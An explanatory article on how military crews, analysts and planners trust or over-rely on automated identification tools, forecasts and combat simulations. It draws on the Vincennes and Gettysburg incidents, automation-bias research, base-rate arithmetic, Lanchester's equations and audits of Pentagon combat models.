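# Trust and reliance on simulations and automated analysis in military and intelligence decisions

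## What trust and reliance mean, and which tools are involved

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use computers to identify aircraft, pick out targets, forecast what an opponent will do and work out how a campaign might unfold. The people who receive these outputs still decide what to do with them, at least formally. Research on trust and reliance is about when those people believe the outputs too much or too little, and what happens as a result. Much of it began in aviation and medicine, well before people could consult language models.

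On 3 July 1988, Captain William Rogers of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had a few minutes to decide whether to fire on an approaching aircraft. His ship was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and picked up the transponder codes that identify them. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), the ship's radar showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code. By then the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 was diving at them, partly because an operator had matched the aircraft with a military signal that probably came from a fighter on the ground. Rogers asked for an update, using a track number that the computer had since given to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. The answer, "descending", described that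 jet. Rogers fired two missiles and destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone aboard.

Rogers's crew disregarded one correct output from the system, and he acted on another that was for a different aircraft, so it is not obvious whether they relied on it too much or too little.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that a tool will help them when they are uncertain and exposed to harm from its errors. Lee and See give nearly the same definition in *Trust in automation* (2004), and most later work on automation starts from theirs. Reliance is what the person does with the tool's output, whether they follow, check, adjust or ignore it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the tool shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the tool, and circumstances limit how far the person can act on that intention. For example, an operator may trust a system and intend to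 use it but not have time to switch it on.

In war the bigger worry is probably the reverse, that a crew thinks poorly of a tool but follows it anyway because a missile might arrive in under a minute and they have nothing else to go on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the general point that someone can have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between how far participants said they trusted an AI system and how often they agreed with its advice, so stated trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," but a crew under fire may not have time to check. A survey in which officers call a tool untrustworthy is therefore weak evidence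 of what they would do with it under fire. It is also hard to tell from a high approval rate in a wartime log what the approvers thought of the tool.

A rival definition treats trust as an intention, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us* combines the two definitions by treating the intention as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. An analyst could hold the same opinion of two tools and act only on the one whose mistakes would do less harm. Other writers reject the word for machines, because trust implies that someone could betray you and software has no motives. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O’Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, reviews this dispute and keeps the word, but uses it only to mean expectations about how the system will perform. It adds that anyone who trusts a mature system is most likely also trusting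 the people who supplied it.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the tool is for the task and conditions at hand. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. A classifier might recognise tanks well in desert daylight but badly under snow, so any single level of trust in it would be wrong in at least one of those conditions. Lee and See use "specificity" to mean how closely a person's trust is tied to a particular function or moment, and "resolution" to mean how well that trust distinguishes large differences in capability from small ones.

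In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea and hit one. The crew's trust lacked specificity, meaning that it did not reflect the condition of their own equipment that night. The ship's equipment for telling friend from foe had been failing on and off for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the sailors on watch did not know it was out of action. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes investigators describing an "expectation and false belief" that this equipment and the data link with other units were working. That expectation would have been reasonable on a ship in good repair. Equipment was only one factor, and the Navy's own summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman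 Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes too little joint training and a crew that did not challenge the mistake forcefully enough.

### Four outcomes

A tool's advice is right or wrong, and the user follows it or doesn't. That gives four outcomes:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user follows it** | Correct use | Error of commission |
| **The user rejects it** | Lost benefit | Correct rejection |

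*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment built around this grid. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Collecting a first answer before giving advice let the researchers distinguish participants who followed the algorithm from those who already agreed with it. For the grid, they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the first answer and the picture showed enough detail to determine the correct one. They coded following wrong advice as "automation bias" and rejecting right advice as "algorithm aversion".

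Changing an answer to match a tool's advice does not by itself show automation bias, which is the tendency to let a tool's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The usual formal definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Mosier and colleagues, describes it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term therefore refers to how someone reached a decision. A participant who studies the wing carefully, misreads it and gives in to bad advice has made an error of commission, which means acting on a tool's wrong advice, but has shown little automation bias.

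The same tendency can produce errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the tool gave no warning. The grid has no cell for these errors because there is no advice to follow or reject, and an experiment that records only responses to advice will miss them. Even with this category added, the Gettysburg shooting is hard to classify. The crew received no alert instructing them to fire on a friendly jet, but they did fire, after seeing contacts marked "unknown" with no friendly reply.

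Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the algorithm is known to do better. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which asked people to make predictions, such as how well business students would do. Participants chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model perform, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Establishing aversion requires a comparison of this kind, between responses to the same mistakes from a person and from a machine.

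By that standard the Vincennes is a doubtful example. Kahn and colleagues offer it as one, arguing that Aegis had identified an airliner and the crew overrode the system. But in Cox's account, the officer coordinating air defence discounted the civilian code because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both civilian and military codes, a reason unrelated to machines. He had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule, but the sailor missed it. The same computer system produced both the report of a descending aircraft and the evidence of a climbing one.

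Over-reliance and under-reliance are broader terms that apply even when nobody knows the user's state of mind. Over-reliance is following an output more than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance is rejecting or neglecting an output that would have improved the decision. Raees and Papangelis use a stricter test, common in recent experiments, under which accepting any incorrect recommendation counts as over-reliance and rejecting any correct one counts as under-reliance. The two usages can lead to opposite conclusions about the same behavior. Suppose a classifier is right 95 times in 100, the crew has no other information, and following the classifier is the best policy available (which also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is). A crew that always follows it will make five errors of commission, which count as over-reliance under the stricter test but not under the first definition.

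Alberdi et al. (2009) object to calling behaviour "over-reliant" because the word suggests a cause. They argue that organisations then turn to training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. The objection seems at least partly right for the Gettysburg, where a clear report that the identification equipment was down would probably have helped the watch more than a general instruction to be sceptical.

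### What the tools produce, and when the user finds out

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends an identification, target or plan, which a person may accept or reject. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, note that militaries have used such systems for decades. Older ones apply fixed rules, for example to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same input always gives the same output. Newer ones learn statistical patterns from data, and how they get from input to output is often hard to follow. Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn that calling the software "support" implies that it strengthens human judgement, when it may weaken it.

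For the study of trust, a tool's output and how soon anyone learns whether it was right matter at least as much as the technique the tool uses. Users who don't know whether past outputs were right have little basis for calibrating their trust.

A classifier labels an object (for example, "hostile aircraft" or "rocket launcher") and usually gives a confidence score. The score is not necessarily a probability. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the label is right only if someone has checked that labels with that score are right 90% of the time. Staff can usually find out within minutes whether an aircraft was labelled correctly, because it lands, attacks, flies past or can be identified from its wreckage. For a building or a person on a target list, finding out can take weeks and an investigation, and if staff reject the label and nobody looks again, they may never learn whether it was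 right.

A forecasting model might give a **probability**, such as a 30 per cent chance of an attack within three months. Whether the attack happens is very little evidence of whether 30 per cent was the right figure, and the user would need dozens of forecasts to judge that. A government may also act on a warning. If no attack follows, the warning could have been a false alarm, or the government's response could have prevented the attack.

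Some systems **recommend a plan** by ranking courses of action, allocating weapons to targets or routing supplies. The commander learns over days or months how the chosen plan turned out, but never learns how the rejected ones would have done. A bad plan can therefore look like good advice if it succeeds only because the enemy was weak.

A combat simulation is a computer model that works out how a fight or campaign would unfold from assumptions about forces, weapons and behaviour. Its output is conditional, such as an estimate of the losses if certain forces met in a certain place and fought in a certain way. Most planned wars never happen. When one does, the forces and the weather differ from those assumed, so a defender of the model can always blame the inputs for a wrong result. Planners therefore rely on validation and accreditation instead of experience. Validation tests how well a model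 represents the real world for a stated purpose, and accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for a stated use. Neither carries over automatically to another purpose, so a model that an army accredited for estimating ammunition needs may be a poor guide to who would win.

A language model's written assessment is a fluent argument that mixes many claims. An analyst can check some of them in minutes by opening the cited document, but the overall judgement (that a leader is bluffing, say) may stay unresolved for years. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

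Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly tested how feedback affects users of this last kind of tool. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a given answer. In the early conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants (the helpful assistant) and always for the wrong answer with others (the unhelpful assistant). Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation went along with the helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the rates were 38 per cent for the helpful assistant and 48 per cent for the unhelpful one, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive in that condition.

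The participants were not analysts (the first experiment used undergraduates), they found the questions hard, and they had only five conversations to learn from. Professionals who could consult sources might do better. But much intelligence work resembles the condition without feedback, and experience alone probably doesn't teach analysts which assessments to believe.

### Who the users are

Weapon crews get one identification at a time and have seconds or minutes to act on it. They have the least opportunity to check it, and they usually learn of a mistake the soonest.

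Kahn and colleagues describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The Corps needed twenty people for this work, compared with more than two thousand in the older cell, which leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

Planners use simulations and recommended courses of action, and normally have days or weeks to consider them. They can run a model again with different assumptions, which a missile crew cannot do. Intelligence analysts work with forecasts and written assessments and can often check the underlying reports, though they may wait years to learn whether a judgment was right.

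Senior commanders and political leaders often see only a briefing, which may leave out the score, the assumptions and the doubts of whoever ran the software. They then rely on the software indirectly, through other people who relied on it. Peers can rely on each other in a similar way. Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, was also tracking Flight 655 that morning. His radar showed a steady climb, and he concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. Cox writes that Carlson kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes, with its newer radar, had better information.

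Few of these people appear in the experimental literature. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices.

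## How much reliance is warranted, and why people miss the mark

Judging whether a crew relied too much on a tool requires a standard for how much reliance was warranted. Decision theory has one for the simplest case, a warning about a single object, based on how likely the warning is to be true and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### When to act on a warning

Suppose software labels an aircraft hostile and the crew must either fire or hold fire. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, given the label and whatever else the crew knows. If they fire, there is a probability of 1 − p that they destroy something harmless, at a cost of C(false alarm). If they hold fire, there is a probability of p that they let an attacker through, at a cost of C(miss). Firing has the lower expected cost when

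p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

Adding p × C(false alarm) to both sides and then dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the usual form of the rule:

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the crew should fire when the aircraft is more likely hostile than not. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, they should fire when the probability that it is hostile is above 10 per cent, and if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, they should wait until it reaches 90 per cent. Someone has to decide how a lost airliner compares with a lost ship, which is a moral and political judgement as well as a military one.

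Estimating p from the tool's accuracy alone can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose a tool correctly labels 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 95 per cent of harmless ones (a track is the system's running record of one object's movements), and 1 track in 100 is hostile. Out of 10,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the tool flags 95 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 harmless tracks, or 495. Of the 590 tracks labelled "hostile", only 95 are hostile, or about 16 per cent.

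The result moves a long way with the base rate, meaning the share of tracks that are hostile to begin with:

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Chance that a "hostile" label is right | How many times as bad as a false alarm a miss must be to justify firing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 53 |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 5.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 0.05 |

The tool is the same in every row, but a crew that sails from a quiet strait into a battle should trust its "hostile" labels much more.

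*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-positive rate will mostly go off when no collision is coming. Better engineering helps, but the required accuracy is high. If 1 track in 100 is hostile and the tool in the example detects 95 per cent of hostile tracks, it would also have to clear about 99.9 per cent of harmless ones for a "hostile" label to be right 90 per cent of the time. Designers can cut false alarms by requiring more evidence before the tool flags a track, but it will then miss more attackers.

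In practice the crew has to guess the base rate. Nobody on the Vincennes had figures on how often an aircraft flying from Bandar Abbas towards a ship in a gunfight was attacking it. A captain who guessed 1 in 10 would have treated the same label very differently from one who guessed 1 in 1,000, and it would be hard to show that either was irrational.

Crews can often check again before deciding whether to fire. Suppose each kind of mistake does 100 units of harm, and a check, which always gives the right answer, does 10 units of harm through lost time. Checking is then better than either firing or holding fire whenever p is between 10 and 90 per cent. A label that is right 16 per cent of the time is therefore a good reason to check but not to fire. If an incoming missile would arrive before the check was finished, checking would be about as harmful as wrongly holding fire, and crews would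 lose that option.

### What a human check adds

The usual remedy for a tool that makes this many mistakes is to have a person review its output. This helps less if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the tool.

Suppose the reviewer has the same two 95 per cent rates as the tool, and the crew acts only when both call a track hostile. If the reviewer uses a different sensor and errs independently, they will wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the 495 false alarms, or about 25, and correctly confirm 90 of the 95 genuine detections. A confirmed label is then right 78 per cent of the time, up from 16 per cent, but about five more attackers are missed.

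Now suppose the reviewer looks at the same radar data as the tool, so in some share of cases whatever causes the tool to err also misleads the reviewer. In the remaining cases, the reviewer's errors are independent of the tool's. The reviewer's accuracy stays at 95 per cent.

| How often the reviewer simply reproduces the tool's judgement | Hostile tracks confirmed | Harmless tracks confirmed | Confirmed labels that are right |
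|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| In half of cases | 93 | 260 | 26% |
| In four-fifths of cases | 94 | 401 | 19% |
| Always | 95 | 495 | 16% |

Most of the benefit is gone by the time half the judgements overlap. An organisation that tested its reviewers separately would find them excellent in every row and might conclude that the combination was safe.

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, found an effect in the same direction with real people. Participants monitored a system for faults with the help of an automated alarm. The more the information given to the participant and the alarm overlapped, the worse the two together were at telling faults from normal operation.

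A person looking at the same photograph as a classifier may still catch its error, for example when it mistakes a shadow for a launcher. But when the data themselves are wrong, nobody who looks only at those data is likely to notice. On the Vincennes, a second officer who asked for an update using the same outdated track number would have got the same answer, "descending". Carlson's radar on the Sides provided the independent check that morning, but he did not share his conclusion.

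The same arithmetic shows how far the label should sway a reviewer. A "hostile" label multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 19 (95 per cent divided by 5 per cent), and a "harmless" label divides them by 19. If the reviewer's own evidence is independent of the tool's, it should therefore have to raise the odds 361 times as much to justify firing at a cleared track as at a flagged one. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tests an older theory that people adjust in the direction the tool indicates, but by less than they should. When the reviewer and the tool share their data, however, a small adjustment is correct, because the label mostly repeats what the reviewer can already see.

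### Review time per item

Even an independent reviewer needs time, and the average available for each item is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of items. If twenty people each work ten hours a day, they can spend two hours on each target when the software proposes 100 a day, twelve minutes when it proposes 1,000, and 72 seconds when it proposes 10,000. In 72 seconds, a reviewer can probably confirm that a picture shows a truck but not identify the driver.

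False alarms use up most of this time when the base rate is low. In the example above, a reviewer who gave every flagged track equal attention would spend 84 per cent of the day on harmless ones.

Kahn and colleagues report that Maven cut the time the 18th Airborne Corps needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, with about a hundredth of the older cell's staff. Much of the work that disappeared was presumably searching and passing on information, which software does faster, so checking did not necessarily fall a hundredfold. But software can increase its output much more easily than an army can train reviewers. As output grows, reviewers will have less time for each proposal unless commanders cap the number of proposals or add staff.

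Reviewers can reduce this problem by passing quickly over clear cases and concentrating on those near the threshold where a mistake would be worst. That only works if the tool's confidence scores are sound enough to identify the clear cases, so reviewers are still relying on the tool to decide which of its outputs to check closely.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Nobody in an operations room calculates how much reliance is warranted. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) supplied much of the vocabulary for how people's behaviour departs from what such calculations would recommend. "Misuse" means over-reliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions, and "disuse" means neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned,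 until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse mainly to false alarms, and they blame designers who balance false alarms against misses without considering the base rate. Wickens and colleagues (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, call this the cry-wolf effect, in which operators who have heard too many false alarms start ignoring true ones. They also cite Sorkin and Woods (1985), who analyzed mathematically how a person performs when backing up an automatic monitor. *Systems with Human Monitors* reports that the pair may outperform the person alone only if the monitor's false alarm rate is fairly low. A designer who tunes the monitor in isolation to catch as much as possible may therefore make the pair perform worse.

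However, some apparent disuse is sensible. If a label is right 16 per cent of the time, and wrongly firing is as bad as wrongly holding fire, the decision rule favours holding fire, and a crew with no time to check would be correct to disregard the alarm. In that case, the fault lies with whoever installed the alarm.

Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who remain, whose job becomes whatever the machine doesn't do. They think abuse encourages both misuse and disuse. A headquarters that assigned twenty reviewers to 10,000 proposals a day would be a good example, and retraining the reviewers would do very little to fix the problem.

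### What trust rests on

Lee and See argue that trust guides how far people rely on a tool when it is too complicated for them to understand fully. They describe three kinds of information that can support this trust. **Performance** is what the tool does, including its record so far. **Process** is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. **Purpose** is why its designers built it and whether people are now using it for that.

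Users of different military tools can learn very different amounts about a tool's performance, process and purpose. A missile crew sees its system perform in drills, but drills may contain far more hostile tracks than a normal patrol, so hostile labels that were nearly always right in training could be mostly wrong at sea. Planners who use a combat simulation usually have no record of its performance for the war they are planning, so they have to depend on its process, if they can follow the model, and on its purpose, which is roughly what accreditation certifies. When a classifier has learned its own statistical patterns, even an expert may find its process hard to inspect, so the crew has to rely on the classifier's record and the manufacturer's description.

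People also infer one kind of information about a system from another. A crew that has seen a system work well may assume its methods are sound, and a planner who understands a model's equations may assume its forecasts will be good. Either assumption can be wrong. Lee and See cite research on trust between people suggesting that trust is fairly stable when it has several foundations and fragile when it has only one. If this carries over to machines, a crew that knows only a system's record should lose faith quickly after a visible failure. A crew that knows why the failure happened has a reason to keep using the system when that cause is absent.

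The base-rate table shows that a "hostile" label from the same tool may have a 2 per cent chance of being right in one week and a 95 per cent chance in another, so a crew's trust would have to change just as much to stay calibrated. In Lee and See's terms, a crew whose trust hardly changes between the two weeks has poor resolution. Its trust might be about right on average and still be wrong for nearly every label.

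General attitudes to machines are a poor guide to who will make these mistakes. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which participants completed a questionnaire meant to measure complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, the people who scored as more complacent caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, and the less complacent caught 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility that needs more research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. An air force that used a questionnaire to select sceptical operators might end up with people who miss more failures.

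### Attention

People can also miss a tool's failure because they are busy. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency, or poor monitoring of automation, and on automation bias in decisions. Researchers had mostly treated these problems separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey explain both through attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

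Operators are justified in checking a tool somewhat less as it becomes more reliable. If the tool is right 90 per cent of the time, about one check in ten will find an error. At 99 per cent it is about one in a hundred, and the operator has other work that visibly needs doing. Checking less becomes over-reliance only when the expected harm from missed errors exceeds the value of the time saved. An experiment that counts missed failures but not what participants achieved on other tasks therefore cannot show that they gave the tool too little attention.

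Attention also helps explain how one crew can over-rely and under-rely on the same system. In the example with 10,000 tracks, five out of six "hostile" labels are wrong, which is likely to cause the cry-wolf effect. But only five of the 9,410 tracks the tool clears are hostile, so an operator could check nearly two thousand cleared tracks for each mistake found. The crew would probably stop checking them. They might learn to ignore both the alarms and the cleared tracks, and ignoring the cleared tracks would produce errors of omission.

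### Aversion after seeing errors

The attention account starts from automation that rarely seems to fail, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found an aversion that appears after people have watched it fail. The tasks in their five studies were to make forecasts about the business students and to rank American states by number of airline passengers. Participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, usually their own. Before choosing, some saw the model's results, some the person's, some both and some neither.

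People made 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model on the students and 90 to 97 per cent more on the airline rankings. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of results, 83 per cent saw the model do better. Even so, seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the person's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the person in only one. Participants who reported equal confidence in both mostly chose the person.

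The size of the model's errors matters, even though the participants' errors were larger. The model misjudged the students by about 23 percentile places on average, compared with 27 to 29 for the participants, so anyone watching saw it miss by a wide margin again and again. Perhaps they thought that a person might improve and a formula would not. This explanation is weaker for the airline task, where the model's error was about half as large as the participants' and many of them still rejected it.

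Participants were also more willing to choose the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts rather than their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose judgement the algorithm would replace, though they caution that this compares separate experiments. If they are right, experienced analysts would probably show more aversion than the students and online workers who took part. The studies also made participants use either the model or the human forecasts for a whole set, usually of ten, with at most ten dollars at stake. A weapon crew can accept one label and reject the next, so it can respond to an error more moderately.

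### Do better tools cause more mistakes?

A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a tool of constantly high accuracy than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, and psychologists often say that people are worse at catching a more accurate tool's errors. But the two kinds of tool differed in steadiness as well as accuracy, so the comparison supports a narrower claim. Users of the varying tool had regular reminders that it could fail, which perhaps kept them alert.

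Still, the mechanism is plausible, because people who rarely find errors have less reason to look for them and less practice at recognising them. Whether this makes better tools dangerous depends on how many outputs are wrong and what share of the wrong ones people follow.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images with 90 per cent accuracy, and analysts follow half of its 100 wrong labels, making 50 errors of commission. A replacement with 99 per cent accuracy gives 10 wrong labels. Even if the analysts stop checking and follow every one, they make only 10 such errors. The share of wrong labels they follow has doubled, but their total errors of commission have fallen by four-fifths. They are also likely to reject fewer correct labels.

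A small improvement could have the opposite effect. If accuracy rises only from 90 to 92 per cent, 80 labels are wrong. If the analysts relax enough to follow 70 per cent of those, they make 56 errors, more than the original 50. So the claim that better tools cause more mistakes is most credible for modest upgrades that change people's habits a lot, such as a new version released with great publicity.

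Large improvements in accuracy can also backfire if the organisation uses them to do more. If an army responds to 99 per cent accuracy by labelling 10,000 images with nobody checking, it makes 100 errors of commission, twice as many as with the old classifier. It also labels 9,900 images correctly. Whether the additional correct labels justify the additional errors depends on what happens to the things in the images.

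An average also doesn't show when the failures occur. If they are scattered, a crew faces them one at a time. But if an enemy learns to deceive the sensor, or a piece of identification equipment fails, as happened on the Gettysburg, many outputs may be wrong in the same hour. A crew that has not had to find an error for months is probably then at its worst at finding them. For weapons, the number of errors under those conditions matters more than the yearly average, and a test in normal conditions will not measure it.

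### Which tendency wins

These theories make opposite predictions, and experiments support both. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues also had more confidence in the model than in the person until they saw it perform, which makes the two sets of findings easier to reconcile. Plausibly, people often favour algorithms at first and turn against them after seeing them make mistakes.

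Logg and colleagues' participants also gave too little weight to advice in general. Someone can prefer an algorithm to a human adviser and still use it less than its accuracy warrants. A study can therefore find in the same people both "appreciation", which compares two advisers, and under-reliance, which compares behaviour with the best available decision.

Heavy workloads and slow feedback presumably favour over-reliance, because users have little time to find mistakes and little chance of hearing about them later. Visible errors, time to think and confidence in one's own skill presumably favour rejection. How much the user knows about AI probably matters too, as Horowitz and Kahn (2023) argue in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. If these guesses are right, a target reviewer in a busy war and an officer in an unhurried experiment could behave in opposite ways even if they had the same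 temperament and training.

But the theories don't give the size of each effect or how the effects combine. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that experimental data will ever let anyone predict this for a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and would rather learn by observing them. They may be too pessimistic about narrow tasks like identifying aircraft, where researchers can measure error rates and response times. Their doubt is harder to dismiss for a ship's watch that has had months of quiet, a false alarm the week before and now an unidentified aircraft closing at speed, because every condition on both lists could apply at once.

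## How combat simulations have compared with real outcomes

Planners seldom learn whether a combat simulation was right. To judge how far to rely on simulations, researchers have therefore had to compare them with a few well-documented battles and with one war that many people forecast publicly.

### From inputs to a result

Many combat models work out losses with equations that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, introduced in 1914. Let A and B be the number of units each side has left, and let a and b be the rates at which one unit of each side destroys enemy units. If every unit can aim at an enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

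dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by 2aA and the second by 2bB makes both right-hand sides equal to −2abAB. So aA² and bB² fall at the same rate, and the difference between them stays constant throughout the battle:

aA² − bB² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, the difference between the squares of two equally effective forces' sizes stays constant as they fight. If 1,000 units fight 800 until one side is gone, the difference at the start is 1,000² − 800², or 360,000. At the end, the square of the larger side's survivors must equal the same number, so 600 are left.

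The result changes quickly if the smaller side's units are better:

| Effectiveness of each unit on the smaller side, relative to the larger side's | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Larger side | 600 |
| 1.2 | Larger side | 482 |
| 1.5 | Larger side | 200 |
| 1.6 | Smaller side | 122 |
| 1.9 | Smaller side | 337 |

The winner changes when the figure for effectiveness reaches about 1.56. That figure has to cover training, morale, terrain and surprise as well as guns, and nobody can measure all of these to within a few per cent before a war. A planner who thinks the true figure is somewhere between 1.2 and 1.9 doesn't know who would win. But if the planner enters 1.5, the program will report 200 survivors, and people who see only that result on a briefing slide can't tell that it depends on a guess.

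The choice of equation is itself a guess. Lanchester's linear law applies when units fire into an area without aiming at individual targets. Each side's losses then depend on both sides' numbers, and a force's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, not by their square. If the smaller side is 1.5 times as effective, it wins under the linear law with 133 units left, whereas it lost under the square law.

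Other models calculate the outcome of each shot from the probability that it hits and the probability that a hit destroys the target. Those probabilities come partly from firing trials. Modellers then combine them with factors that rest on judgement or on the output of other models, as the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) points out, so the result is only as reliable as the least reliable of these numbers.

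### The audit of 1980

*Models, Data, And War* (1980), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited the American government for Congress, examined the models the Pentagon used to help decide what forces it needed for a war in Europe. The report drew on more than 900 technical reports and articles and on interviews with officials and modellers.

GAO's main argument was that people were treating combat models like engineering models. Anyone can check a calculation of how far an artillery shell will fly, because its flight follows known physical laws. But GAO called the question of how many divisions NATO needs a "squishy" problem, meaning one with no well-defined mathematical form. Two analysts with the same knowledge can build plausible models of such a problem that lead to opposite conclusions, and nobody can prove either model wrong.

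The casualty rates in a model called IDAGAM came from 37 engagements in the Second World War and Korea. Fifteen of these took place on Okinawa and two in France, but analysts used the results to study armoured warfare in Germany. In another model, CEM, the level of losses depended mainly on a "k-factor". Modellers calculated its value by working backwards from the result of a particular engagement, such as one from a war game or a field experiment. They did not document the values or the engagements.

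The models also used different versions of Lanchester's laws. CEM used the linear law for missiles fired at attack aircraft, while a model called LULEJIAN used an approximation of the square law, and GAO admitted that it did not know which was correct. If 20 NATO tanks meet 60 Warsaw Pact tanks, NATO's tanks must be three times as effective to break even under the linear law and nine times as effective under the square law. The square law is therefore a strong argument for buying more tanks instead of better ones.

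Some of the mistakes were simple mathematical errors. A 1973 appraisal found that in the ATLAS model, documented in 1969, and in a successor from 1971, air support for ground troops had no effect on the battle because it cancelled out in the equations. Until then, anyone who used either model to decide how many attack aircraft to buy would have got the impression that the aircraft did not help ground troops.

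The Pentagon replied that senior officials did not depend heavily on models. They read studies, and each study's director decided how much to trust the model. Details of how the model worked seldom went beyond the director. This is partly reassuring, because a good director can reject an implausible result, but it also means that officials relied on assumptions they had never seen. For a study of how many tanks to keep in reserve, one analyst ran the LULEJIAN model from beginning to end, and the only record of the office's extensive changes to it was in an analyst's personal notes.

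### The base of sand

Eleven years later, Davis and Blumenthal (1991), who built such models themselves, were harsher. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, they called the Pentagon's approach to combat models "fatally flawed". They thought the Pentagon was spending eagerly on faster computers and linked war games but very little on finding out whether the models' assumptions about combat were true.

They thought military organisations accepted models for bad reasons. An organisation might approve a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one but faster, because it made the organisation's own weapons look good, or because it matched the most senior relevant officer's impressions. In 1989 NATO wanted to know the smallest force that could still cover its front. Analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and the people presenting them did not at first mention the inconsistency.

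Davis and Blumenthal also describe how models can do harm even when nobody consults one before a decision. Officers in large exercises "learned" that certain regions were impassable, because the game gave each hexagon on the map a single average terrain, and that attacks fail without a big advantage in numbers, because the models gave too little credit for surprise and manoeuvre. Organisations then ask experienced officers whether a model's results look right. If those officers got part of their experience from similar models, their judgement is not fully independent of the models and is a much weaker check than it seems.

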